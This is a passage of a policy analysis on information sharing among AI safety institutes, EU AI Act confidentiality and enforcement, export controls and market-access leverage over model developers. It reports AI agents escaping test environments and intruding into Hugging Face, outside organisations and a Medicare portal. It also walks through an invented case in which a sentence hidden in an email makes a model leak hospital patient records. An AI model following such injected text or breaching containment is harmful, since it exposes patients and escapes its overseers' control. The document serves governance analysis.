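The American and British institutes made the first agreement between two institutes in April 2024. The UK government's *Collaboration on the safety of AI* (2024) summarises it but doesn't include its text. They intended to share information "across the breadth of their activities", subject to national laws, regulations and contracts. The exception for contracts matters most here, because a developer's contract with one institute can stop that institute from telling the other what it found. Even less detail is public about Britain's 2026 agreement with Australia. The Australian Government's *Overview of the memorandum of understanding on artificial intelligence safety and security* (2026) contains no confidentiality terms.

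Britain has published more of its agreements with developers. Its *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and Anthropic on AI opportunities* dates from February 2025, and its *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities* from July 2025. Both are voluntary and non-binding. The OpenAI memorandum raises the possibility of a new programme for sharing technical information with AISI and of spreading knowledge about models across government.

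The fullest text is the UK government's *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind* (2025). It promises AISI "priority technical access" to frontier models and runs for 36 months, but it doesn't specify whether access comes before release or who may read the findings. Its only data-handling terms concern privacy law.

In the United States, NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* announced the first agreements with developers in 2024. Neither those agreements nor the 2026 ones are public.

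| Agreement | What is public | Terms on sharing findings with others |
|---|---|---|
| US and UK institutes, 2024 | Summary | Subject to laws, regulations and contracts |
| Australia and UK, 2026 | Overview | None published |
| UK and OpenAI, 2025 | Memorandum | Possible sharing across the UK government; no published rule for foreign partners |
| UK and Google DeepMind, 2025 | Full memorandum | None |
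| CAISI and developers, 2024 and 2026 | Announcements | Evaluators from across the US government may take part; no published rule for foreign partners |

The British memoranda allow separate binding agreements, which probably contain the actual confidentiality terms. A new college would have to ask each institute what its existing contracts forbid. An institute that can't disclose this could still get the developers it has contracts with to sign a short waiver for the college.

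### What EU law requires

If the European Commission joined a college, it would still be bound by legal duties that it can't negotiate away. Article 78 of the EU AI Act requires the Commission and national authorities to protect trade secrets, including source code, as well as inspections, legal proceedings, security interests and classified information. They may request only data that is strictly necessary, must keep it secure and must delete it when they no longer need it. A college that wants to compare a new model with last year's should therefore record that purpose, because the old results may otherwise be deleted.

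Article 78 protects the originator less than banking law does. An authority must in certain cases consult the EU authority that supplied the information before disclosing it, but doesn't need its agreement. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, a law on the security of digital products, requires the originating authority's "prior agreement", according to the text published by the law firm Hannes Snellman. Neither rule gives a foreign institute any say, because both cover exchanges among EU authorities.

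Article 78 lets the Commission and member states send confidential information to "regulatory authorities" outside the Union if they have an adequate confidentiality arrangement with them. AISI and CAISI test models but don't regulate them, so a cautious lawyer might conclude that neither qualifies. A ministry with regulatory powers might solve this by signing the arrangement on the institute's behalf. That wouldn't affect information sent to Brussels, which developers worry about more.

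Oxford Law Blogs (2025) criticised Article 78 for letting companies use trade secrecy to obstruct regulators. This seems overstated for frontier models, because the article mostly limits what authorities may disclose, and the European Commission can demand even source code and weights. Under its 2026 implementing regulation, the Commission can also require a company to justify its secrecy claims document by document during proceedings that could lead to a fine. It can overrule a claim after giving the company at least a week to object.

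Article 3 of that regulation covers the independent experts who test models for the Commission. They must declare their interests, keep what they learn confidential and maintain proper security throughout the appointment. The Commission checks their security before appointing them and can dismiss them if it becomes inadequate. The developer can object to an expert if it gives reasons. Experts must also keep sensitive information available to the Commission. A tester who worked for both a partner institute and the Commission might have to keep information about a model secret for the institute while making it available to the Commission, so a college should give those jobs to different people.

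Fining proceedings could also expose an institute's own secrets. The outside lawyers and technical experts of a company facing a fine can read the Commission's file, normally without redactions. Under Article 9, anyone who volunteers a document for the proceedings accepts that it may be read this way. Article 8 excludes confidential information belonging to "other competent authorities", but it is unclear whether a foreign testing institute counts as one. In exceptional circumstances, the Commission can withhold a document after weighing the harm to whoever supplied it against the company's right to a defence. That test doesn't mention harm to the public, which is the main danger with attack code. An institute would be wise to leave such code out of anything it sends for a case.

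### Sharing with foreign nationals

US export-control law can restrict a conversation inside one building, because its rules on releasing controlled technology to foreigners also apply within the country. A CAISI engineer might need a licence to explain controlled source code to a British colleague on secondment in the United States. The British institute might need another before it shared that information with an Indian employee in London. The June 2026 directive on Anthropic's models went further and covered every foreign person.

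These rules generally don't apply to published information. A college could therefore find it legally easier to disclose a flaw publicly than to brief one partner in confidence, which is the wrong incentive while the flaw is unfixed.

The lead institute should keep controlled technology out of most documents by putting code and design details in an annex and marking who may read it, by nationality if necessary. Scores, descriptions of the damage and advice on what to switch off are unlikely to contain any. The institute should also ask the Commerce Department for a standing licence that names the member institutes, since applying for one during a three-week test would probably take too long. Other members will have their own restrictions, such as the proposed British limits on which countries can receive information.

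### Clauses for a shared agreement

No published agreement between AI institutes contains a full set of these terms, so the wording and deadlines below are proposals.

| Clause | Draft wording |
|---|---|
| Permitted use | Members may use what they receive to test the model, protect people and systems, and advise their governments on the risks. A member that wants to use it as evidence for a penalty needs the originator's written consent. |
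| Onward sharing | The originator marks who may read each part. Members pass it on only with the originator's written consent. The originator answers a request within three working days and gives reasons for a refusal. |
| Security standard | Members protect each part at the level its marking requires and keep a list of everyone who has read it. Another member may inspect these arrangements once a year. |
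| Breach notice | A member that suspects a leak tells the originator and the secretariat within 24 hours, even if it doesn't yet know the cause. The originator tells the developer if the leak affects it. |
| Legal demands | A member that receives a court order, an information request or a parliamentary demand tells the originator before it answers, unless the law forbids this. It claims every exemption that properly applies. |
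| Publication | Members publish a summary within 30 days of the model's release. The developer may ask them to remove trade secrets and unfixed flaws, but not conclusions. |
| Urgent exceptions | A member may warn anyone who can prevent death, serious injury or major damage, without waiting for consent. It gives only the detail they need and tells the originator at the same time. |
| Exit | A member that leaves gets nothing new. It returns or destroys what it holds within 30 days, except for records it must keep by law, and its duty of secrecy continues. |

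Members are most likely to quarrel over the urgent exception. If it is too wide, a member can publish anything by calling it urgent, but if it depends on consent, the originator can block a warning for the same reasons the Bank of England kept quiet about BCCI. Letting the member act first and justify itself afterwards puts secrets at greater risk but protects hospitals better. The wording allows warnings only to people who can prevent the harm, so it doesn't cover a press release unless the public needs to act.

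The agreement should also stop one member from classifying another's work. If Borvia uses its own methods to find a flaw in the model and Aldria then confirms it with secret methods, Aldria can classify its confirmation but not Borvia's finding. This rule would protect Borvia much less if Borvia had done its testing inside Aldria's classified facility, because Aldria would decide what could leave.

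### One finding, from discovery to publication

In this invented case, a developer in Aldria plans to release a model on day 30. Borvia's institute starts testing it on day 6 and finds on day 9 that a sentence hidden in an email can make the model copy a hospital's patient records to a stranger. The trick works in 14 of 20 attempts.

Borvia divides what it knows into three documents. A one-page notice describes the danger and who would be exposed to it. A test report gives the settings and scores, and an annex contains the hidden sentence. The developer gets all three the same day because it has to fix the problem. Aldria's institute gets them too, and reproduces the attack in 12 of 20 attempts. With so few attempts, the difference between 14 and 12 could easily be due to chance.

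Cantara's regulator receives the notice and the report but not the annex. It knows that the flaw is serious and that two institutes have seen it, which is enough to decide whether to ask for more. If it wants the hidden sentence, it can ask Borvia for consent or use its own legal powers to test the model. Dorland, in the wider group, receives the notice and advice to keep the model away from hospital email until the members report a repair.

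On day 18 the developer supplies a repaired version, and Borvia tries the attack another 20 times without success. This gives only limited reassurance, because an attack that still worked 14% of the time would fail 20 times in a row in about one case out of 20. An attack that worked 1.5% of the time would have the same chance of failing 200 times in a row. Borvia runs the 200 attempts, tries some variations on the sentence and tells the members on day 21 that the repair seems to work.

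The same sentence might work on other companies' models. The first developer would probably prefer its rivals not to hear about the flaw, but the finding belongs to Borvia, and a warning needn't reveal trade secrets. Kolt and colleagues suggest a principle of reciprocity, under which developers that report their own risks receive reports about others'. That is a good incentive to share routine information, but when the risk is an attack on hospitals, Borvia should warn every developer whose model could be vulnerable, whether or not it takes part.

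After the release, the members publish a summary of the type of flaw, the tests and the repair. They hold back the exact sentence until the other developers have had time to check their models. If the first developer had launched without a repair, the urgent exception would have let the members warn hospitals by day 30.

Parts of this sequence have happened. Whittaker's *Government–industry collaboration to improve frontier AI model security* describes how Anthropic and OpenAI gave AISI and CAISI deep access to test their safeguards, then reported publicly on the work in October 2025. Institutes can therefore share findings with developers, and the findings can then be made public, by agreement. Those tests were voluntary, and the parties didn't have to settle what a regulator could do with the results.

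### Evidence for testing and evidence for fines

Developers' fear of fines is reasonable. In an invented example, a developer expects a voluntary test to save it 10 by finding flaws before customers do. If regulators can use the results freely, there is a 20% chance that the test leads to a fine of 100 that the developer would otherwise have avoided. The expected cost is 20, so the developer refuses the test. If limits on use cut that chance to 5%, the expected cost is 5 and the developer accepts. Allowing free use therefore brings the regulator no fine from the test and leaves the flaws in the model.

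Some governments have accepted this reasoning in other fields. American pilots can report their own safety mistakes to NASA, and the aviation regulator may not use those reports to punish them unless an accident or crime was involved. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act also restricts how regulators can use the threat information that companies supply under it.

But a regulator can't promise to ignore what it knows. If Cantara's regulator read Borvia's notice, did nothing and then saw patient records stolen, it could hardly excuse itself to the patients by saying it had learned of the flaw in confidence. Article 8 of the European Commission's implementing regulation also preserves the Commission's right to use information necessary to prove an infringement, and a non-binding memorandum couldn't take that right away.

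The best compromise is probably to let a regulator use a finding to prevent harm and to decide where to investigate, but to require it to gather its own evidence before it imposes a fine. Developers may object that a good tip is nearly as damaging as evidence, since the regulator would know exactly what to ask for. They would be partly right, but they would still gain time to repair the flaw and a chance to answer the regulator's own tests. Cantara could commit to such a rule if its law allowed. The Commission might only be able to state that it intends to use its discretion this way, which a nervous developer would value less.

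The protection should also end if the developer releases the model knowing that a serious flaw remains. Otherwise a company could report its worst problems to the college, leave them unrepaired and use the agreement to protect itself. The originator should then be required to let its report be used as evidence, including the date on which it told the developer.

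## What a regulator can do when it is left out

An AI institute that a developer turns away can usually only ask again or offer something more useful. A regulator may also have market-access power, the legal ability to restrict or stop the supply of a product in its territory, which can make refusal expensive for the developer. Among members of the international network of institutes, the European Union has the clearest such power over frontier models, which the European Commission has been able to use since 2 August 2026.

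### The Commission's powers

*How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes escalating powers. The Commission's AI Office can request documents, then evaluate the model itself, and finally require the developer to act. The Commission can fine a developer that refuses at any stage.

*Article 92*, in the European Commission's online edition of the AI Act, lets the AI Office evaluate a model if the information it has gathered isn't enough to judge whether the developer is complying, or if it wants to investigate a systemic risk. A systemic risk is roughly a danger from the most capable models that could spread widely through the EU. The Office must first consult the AI Board, where the member states sit. A request for access must state its legal basis, purpose, reasons and deadline, as well as the fines for refusing.

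Being left out of another government's tests is therefore not enough to justify a request. The Commission would have to explain what it still needed to know, which shouldn't be hard if it had only a summary from a foreign institute. Consulting the Board could take longer. The Board met on 18 November and expected to meet next in early March (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). A developer could finish testing and release a model between two meetings, so the Commission can presumably consult the Board in writing.

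Under *Article 93*, the European Commission can ask a developer to comply with certain duties, to reduce a serious risk that an evaluation has revealed, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can also make a developer's promises legally binding. This power might be the most useful for a regulator that wants regular access, since a developer could promise to hand over each new model a fixed number of days before release. But the article covers only promises to reduce a systemic risk, so the Commission would have to argue that early testing does that.

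The ceiling for fines is 3% of the developer's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to the European Commission's *Article 101*. For an invented developer with a turnover of €30 billion, the maximum would be €900 million. For one with €200 million, 3% would be only €6 million, so the €15 million ceiling would apply. The Commission has to show that the developer acted intentionally or negligently, and the EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine. The ceiling is the same for refusing access as for breaking the Act's other rules. (Christoph gives a ceiling of 1% for refusing access, but the article contains no such figure.)

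Fines are too slow to get a regulator into a test that is already under way. The developer has at least 21 days to answer the Commission's preliminary findings, which is as long as the three-week test in the earlier invented example. Under the Digital Services Act, an EU law on online platforms, the Commission opened a case against X in December 2023 and took two years to fine it €120 million. Under the 2026 implementing regulation, which the Future of Life Institute reproduces, the Commission has five years to impose a fine, and a request for access restarts that period. A developer therefore can't avoid a fine by stalling for a few months, but the fine would mainly affect how it treated the next request.

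Interim measures could block a release in time. Under Article 5 of the same regulation, the European Commission can keep a model off the market before it opens formal proceedings. It can do so only if there is an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects, and if it finds at first sight that the developer has broken the Act. The Commission wrote this regulation under provisions of the Act that let it set detailed procedures. A developer could argue that blocking a release goes beyond procedure, and no court has ruled on that question yet.

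### What the Commission has used so far

The Commission has mostly asked questions. According to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the AI Office prefers to start with informal "technical compliance dialogues" and may use its formal powers if those are not enough. Mätzler, whose firm represents model developers in the EU, reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August. He found the earlier supervision "very cooperative" and the new requests harder than their title, "Simple request for information", suggested.

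Two incidents from the summer led to further requests. An OpenAI agent had escaped its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets, and an Anthropic model had got into the systems of three outside organisations. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported in October that the EU was investigating both companies. Citing the same report, Constantin's *AI must remain under human direction* (2026) adds that both had volunteered documents which the AI Office considered insufficient. If their formal answers are insufficient too, the Commission will have one of the two grounds for evaluating a model.

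According to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, published on 25 November, the AI Office asked about every case in which a model had breached containment, including whether the breach had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since. According to Uuk, the Commission also wanted to know about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

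By early December there was no public record of the Commission demanding access under Article 92, restricting a model, ordering interim measures or fining a developer under the Act. As far as is publicly known, Anthropic gave ENISA access to Mythos 5 voluntarily. The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* reports that the EU had asked for Mythos for months before Anthropic agreed in June, weeks before the new powers took effect. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, had said that access to models "will become mandatory" in August where necessary, according to Agence Europe. The approaching deadline may have helped persuade Anthropic, but neither side has said so.

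The Commission has had at least one apparently clear breach of the Act to deal with. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) says the Commission has acknowledged that OpenAI failed to file a required report about an incident in May involving RubyGems, a software distribution service. If the breach has no consequences, developers will take requests for access less seriously.

Limited staffing may partly explain the caution. Agence Europe reported that 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety. Christoph cites the think tank Pour Demain's recommendation that the office have at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models by 2030. The Commission can appoint outside experts to evaluate a model, but few people are qualified. A regulator that demands access and then lacks the staff to use it will find its next demand harder to justify.

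### Models that are unreleased or kept in-house

The Commission's powers are least certain before a model is released, which is when a college would want to test it. Under the Act, making a model available on the market means supplying it for distribution or use in the EU in the course of business, even free of charge (Springlex, *Article 93 Power to request measures*). Placing it on the market means doing this for the first time (Springlex, 2024). A model that only the developer's staff in San Francisco can use has not been made available or placed on the market.

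Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher in Brussels, told Soares that there was no clear consensus on how the powers apply to models still in testing, because the Act is essentially a law about products. The Commission told Soares that developers of the most advanced models have duties that begin with the main training run and last until the model is retired. For example, a developer must notify the Commission when it knows that it is developing such a model, which would make little sense if the Act applied only after release.

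Recital 97 of the Act, which explains the law but isn't binding by itself, supports both sides. In the passage that Mishcon de Reya reproduces, the duties should always apply to models with systemic risk because of the harm they could do, while some other models are exempt when a company uses them only internally. But the recital also excludes models that a company uses before release solely for research, development and prototyping. Constantin reports that lawyers think this exception means the Act doesn't cover testing.

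Many cases could depend on the phrase "sole purpose". Apollo Research argues that the Act covers a model used inside a company unless the company developed and uses it only for scientific research, though it calls the matter "an open question". Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, also argues that the Act may cover models that are never released to the public. A company could hardly claim that it uses a model only for scientific research if the model handles its payroll. It would have a better argument for a model that only helps to build the next model, although that is one of the internal uses that worry people most.

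The table gives the likely position at each stage. The Commission might have to defend any of the uncertain entries in court.

| Stage of the model | Can the Commission demand access? | Can it restrict the model? |
|---|---|---|
| In training or testing, with no other use | Disputed, because of the research exception | There is no supply in the EU to restrict |
| In use for the developer's own business | Probably, if it poses a systemic risk | There is still no supply in the EU to restrict |
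| Finished and about to be released | Arguably | Possibly, through interim measures, if the developer seems to have broken the Act |
| On sale in the EU | Yes, if the grounds for an evaluation exist | Yes, where necessary and appropriate |

The last row has a temporary exception. Developers of models on the market before 2 August 2025 generally have until 2 August 2027 to comply, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini. The exception makes little difference to access before release, since it doesn't cover new models.

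A developer with an unreleased model usually has older ones on sale in the EU, so it still has EU business to lose. But the Commission would struggle to justify withdrawing an old model just because the developer had refused to show it a new one. It would first have to establish that the refusal broke the Act, which again depends on whether the Act covers the new model.

### How financial regulators have used market access

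After BCCI collapsed, the Basel Committee's minimum standards of 1992 gave host supervisors a firmer basis for keeping poorly supervised banks out. Under the standards, a capable home authority should supervise the whole banking group, home and host should both agree before a bank opens abroad, and the host should be able to get information about the bank. A host that found any of these conditions unmet could restrict the bank or refuse it entry. A 1991 US law had already given the Federal Reserve similar power to reject foreign banks without adequate home supervision and, in some cases, to close their existing offices.

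American supervisors showed in 1995 that they would close a foreign bank's US business. Daiwa Bank told Japan's finance ministry in early August that one of its traders in New York had hidden losses of $1.1 billion, but the Federal Reserve didn't hear about them until mid-September. In November the American authorities ordered Daiwa to end its US banking business within about three months. They couldn't punish the ministry for not telling them, but other Japanese banks now knew that they might lose their US business if they hid a loss.

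A host can also let a bank in but require it to keep enough capital and cash in its local business to protect that business if the parent gets into trouble. This is called ring-fencing. A 2014 Federal Reserve rule required foreign banks with at least $50 billion of US assets outside their branches to put their American subsidiaries under one local holding company. That company had to meet American capital and liquidity requirements, so the Federal Reserve could rely less on assurances from home supervisors.

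A frontier model is harder to ring-fence. The EU could ask a developer to run its European service on computers in Europe, where inspectors could check which version customers were getting, but they would learn nothing about the next model, which the developer would be training elsewhere. The Act does require developers from outside the EU to appoint a representative there, so the Commission at least has someone to send its requests to.

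Securities regulators put pressure on each other as well as on firms. Many members of IOSCO couldn't initially sign its 2002 memorandum on sharing information because their laws didn't let them meet its terms. IOSCO set a target for all members to sign or commit to signing by 2010. In 2013 it began publishing the names of those that had not signed and limiting their role in running the organisation. The penalty was mild, but regulators could point to it when a parliament was slow to change the law. Similar pressure would probably help institutes that are willing to share but lack legal permission. It would have less effect on a government that withholds models deliberately, particularly the US government, because the network could hardly limit the role of the country where most of the developers are based.

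The closest precedent for the AI case is a dispute over auditors whose home government had forbidden them to share information. American law requires the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) to inspect the auditors of companies listed in the United States, including foreign auditors. China wouldn't allow full inspections, citing secrecy and national security. In 2013 the two sides signed a memorandum on exchanging audit documents, but the PCAOB still couldn't inspect freely.

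In December 2020 Congress passed a law that would ban trading in a company's shares if the PCAOB could not inspect its auditor for three years in a row. Roughly 200 Chinese companies were at risk. In August 2022 the Chinese authorities agreed to inspections, and PCAOB inspectors spent the autumn in Hong Kong, where they chose which audits to examine and saw unredacted papers. In December the PCAOB announced that it had complete access for the first time. It later reported serious deficiencies in seven of the eight audits it had examined.

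The American threat was credible because the law set the deadline and officials couldn't quietly bargain it away. It also did Americans relatively little harm, since investors could buy other shares. A European government would have more trouble replacing a leading AI model, because most alternatives come from companies under the same home government. China also wanted its companies to keep their access to American investors, whereas the American government may care less whether one AI developer can sell one model in Europe.

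### When the home government objects

An invented example shows why a developer's answer may depend on its home government. A host regulator wants to test a new model. The developer thinks there is a 20% chance that refusing will cost it €900 million in fines or lost sales, so the expected cost of refusing is €180 million. It puts the expected cost of sharing, from risks such as leaks and a delayed launch, at €100 million. It therefore shares the model, and would do so whenever the chance of losing the €900 million was above about 11%.

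Now suppose the home government doesn't want the model shared and could cancel the developer's contracts or delay its licences. The developer puts the expected cost of that at €500 million. This raises the total cost of sharing to €600 million, so the developer refuses.

| Situation | Expected cost of refusing | Expected cost of sharing | Developer's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home government doesn't object | €180 million | €100 million | Share |
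| Home government objects | €180 million | €600 million | Refuse |
| Home objects, and the host's threat becomes 50% likely | €450 million | €600 million | Refuse |
| Home objects, and the host's threat becomes 70% likely | €630 million | €600 million | Share, but only just |
| Home accepts a more limited test | €180 million | €90 million | Share |

The host could try to make its threat more convincing, but it would need to raise the chance above two-thirds. Even then, the home government could raise its own penalty. The developer might also stop selling the model in the host country, which would leave everyone there worse off.

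The host does better to bargain with the home government. The last row assumes that the home government's main worries are the weights leaving the country and foreign testers starting before it has patched its own computers. The host agrees to test through an interface and start several days later. This reduces the home government's expected penalty to €50 million and the developer's other risks to €40 million. The host learns less than it wanted, but it gets to test the model without making a new threat.

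The real figures could be much more one-sided. Executives can go to prison for wilfully breaching US export controls. If the US government had a valid order against sharing a model, no European fine would be likely to persuade the developer to share it. The Chinese auditors faced the same conflict. They couldn't obey American law without breaking Chinese law, and the inspections began only after the two governments made a deal.

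The host therefore needs something that the home government wants. It could offer to share its test results, to warn American agencies first about flaws in software they use, or to give them early access to models from its own developers. France could offer access to Mistral's models, although Washington may not value that highly. The Netherlands is home to ASML, the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips. Threatening to withhold those machines would get Washington's attention, but it would turn a dispute about testing into a much bigger one about trade.

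### Options without market-access power

Most institutes and many regulators can't block a model, but some of their other options can also influence the developer's home government. Britain recovered its access in October 2026 through talks with Washington, without any new law. The EU is also trying diplomacy. Uuk, summarising the Financial Times, reports that Brussels has renewed its push for a global agreement on AI since the American midterm elections weakened President Trump, and that Virkkunen is pursuing it through the G7, the G20 and the United Nations. Talks can remove an objection that no fine could overcome, but the same administration or the next one can raise it again.

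Governments also buy AI models. A health ministry could write into its contract that it won't install a new model until its institute has tested a version with reduced safeguards. The ministry would need no new powers to do this, and a developer that wanted its business on launch day would have a reason to allow the test before then. But one contract may not be worth enough. Suppose it would earn the developer €20 million and the risks of sharing are still €100 million. The developer would refuse one such ministry, but if six governments had the same clause and accepted one shared test, agreeing would earn it €120 million.

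The same arithmetic applies to joint demands by regulators. Five hosts that could each impose an expected cost of €30 million would fail if they acted separately, but would succeed if they jointly demanded one test that satisfied them all. The developer's best reply would be to offer the largest host private access so that it dropped out. The hosts should therefore agree beforehand that whichever of them gets access will share at least its warnings with the rest.

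An institute without early access can still test the public version. This is less useful than testing before release, but a government can make it more useful by delaying adoption in public services. If hospitals and tax offices wait two weeks after release to adopt a new model, the institute has that time to find faults that would affect them. The delay doesn't protect them from an outside attacker who uses the model on the first day.

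Useful expertise costs more to build but is harder for a developer to dismiss. A country could collect realistic tests of fraud in its own language or build a copy of its power grid's control system, and offer to test each new model with them. The developer would get a test it couldn't easily make itself. Such an offer persuades a developer only as long as the developer's home government doesn't object, as AISI found with Mythos 5.1.

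Passing a new law takes the longest. A small country could save some of the effort by relying on EU enforcement, and Christoph suggests that regulators elsewhere could build on what the Commission learns if the information is in a form they can use. The Act's confidentiality rules would limit how much the Commission could share. The small country would still have to decide what to do if a model was acceptable to the Commission but dangerous to the country itself.

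Australia's experience shows why a government might still want a law. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, in June 2026, and that the government heard about it only in September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". Australia had a testing institute, belonged to the international network and had signed an agreement with Britain's AISI in May, but none of these obliged OpenAI to warn the government.

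Early access might not have prevented the breach, because an agent that behaves well in a test can still behave badly later. A duty to report incidents would have been more directly useful. Australia's existing rules on data breaches mainly require the organisation that holds the data to report a breach, which is little help if that organisation doesn't know about it. A new rule could require a developer to report within, say, 72 hours of learning that its agent has entered an Australian system without permission. This would be easier to justify to the US government than a demand to see unreleased models, since the developer would only have to describe what its agent had done to someone else's system.

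Australia could then ask for more if the reports showed a pattern. Repeated intrusions by one developer's agents, for example, would be a good reason to test that developer's next model before connecting it to government systems. A country that starts by demanding the weights may be refused both the weights and the reports.

### Delay, retaliation and in-house use

Critics of market-access threats worry first that users in the host country will have to wait longer for new models. Developers already release some models later in Britain and the EU than in the United States, and a firm that expects a long argument with a regulator may launch elsewhere first. Suppose a model is worth €30 million a week to users in the host country and has a 10% chance of causing €1 billion of damage there. A test that halves this chance is worth €50 million, which justifies a delay of nearly 12 days but not a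 month. A regulator therefore needs to set a deadline for itself as well as for the developer.

Blocking a model also protects a country less than blocking a bank does. If a host country had kept BCCI out, its residents couldn't have deposited money with a local branch. If the EU keeps out a model that is good at hacking, criminals elsewhere can still use it against European hospitals, while European defenders lose access to it. The developer may therefore not believe a threat to block such a model. A threat makes more sense when the danger comes from local use, as with a model that leaks patient records.

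Retaliation is a serious risk for the EU and a greater one for smaller countries. The Next Web reports that President Trump threatened "substantial" tariffs after Brussels fined Google $1 billion in July under a different law, the Digital Markets Act. Something similar happened in banking, where European officials protested against the Federal Reserve's 2014 rule on local holding companies, and the EU adopted a comparable requirement for large foreign banking groups in 2019. In AI, the home government could retaliate by cutting off access to the models. The Commerce Department showed that this is possible in June, when it cut off every foreign user of Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

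The Commission began sending information requests in August despite the tariff threat. Such requests are a sensible place to start because they take nothing away from local users and give the home government little to retaliate against. But a regulator that only asks questions will eventually get poor answers. In an open letter to EU leaders, which Uuk summarises, the signatories ask the Commission to follow up with evaluations and, if necessary, fines and removal from the market. They also want the EU to be able to verify the computing use and test results that developers report, because the strictest duties depend largely on the developers' own declarations.

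Threats are weakest against models that a developer never plans to sell, because the Commission can't withdraw them from the market. According to Andrš, OpenAI's technical report found that an "internal-only research model" had the broadest confirmed role in the Hugging Face break-in. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, told Soares that a company can also say it has shut down the offending model and moved to another. Pandit would rather regulators spell out what they could require to prevent the next incident, which might include cutting a model's internet access until the developer had fixed its safety problems.

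The developer would have to apply such a measure in its own laboratory, which a European inspector may have no right to enter. The Commission could still fine the company through its European business if the Act covers the model. An embedded evaluator could check that the internet connection was off, provided the developer and the home government allowed it to report what it found.

If the Act doesn't cover in-house models, a host can still use laws that don't depend on a sale, such as those on computer crime and data protection. These laws apply after the damage is done, and hacking offences usually require intent, which is hard to prove against a company whose agent did something nobody had asked for. Gori raised a related problem with the EU's law on liability for defective products, which lets a manufacturer argue in its defence that it never meant the product to leave its control. A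 court would have to decide whether a developer need only say that it didn't want the break-in, or must also show what it did to prevent it.
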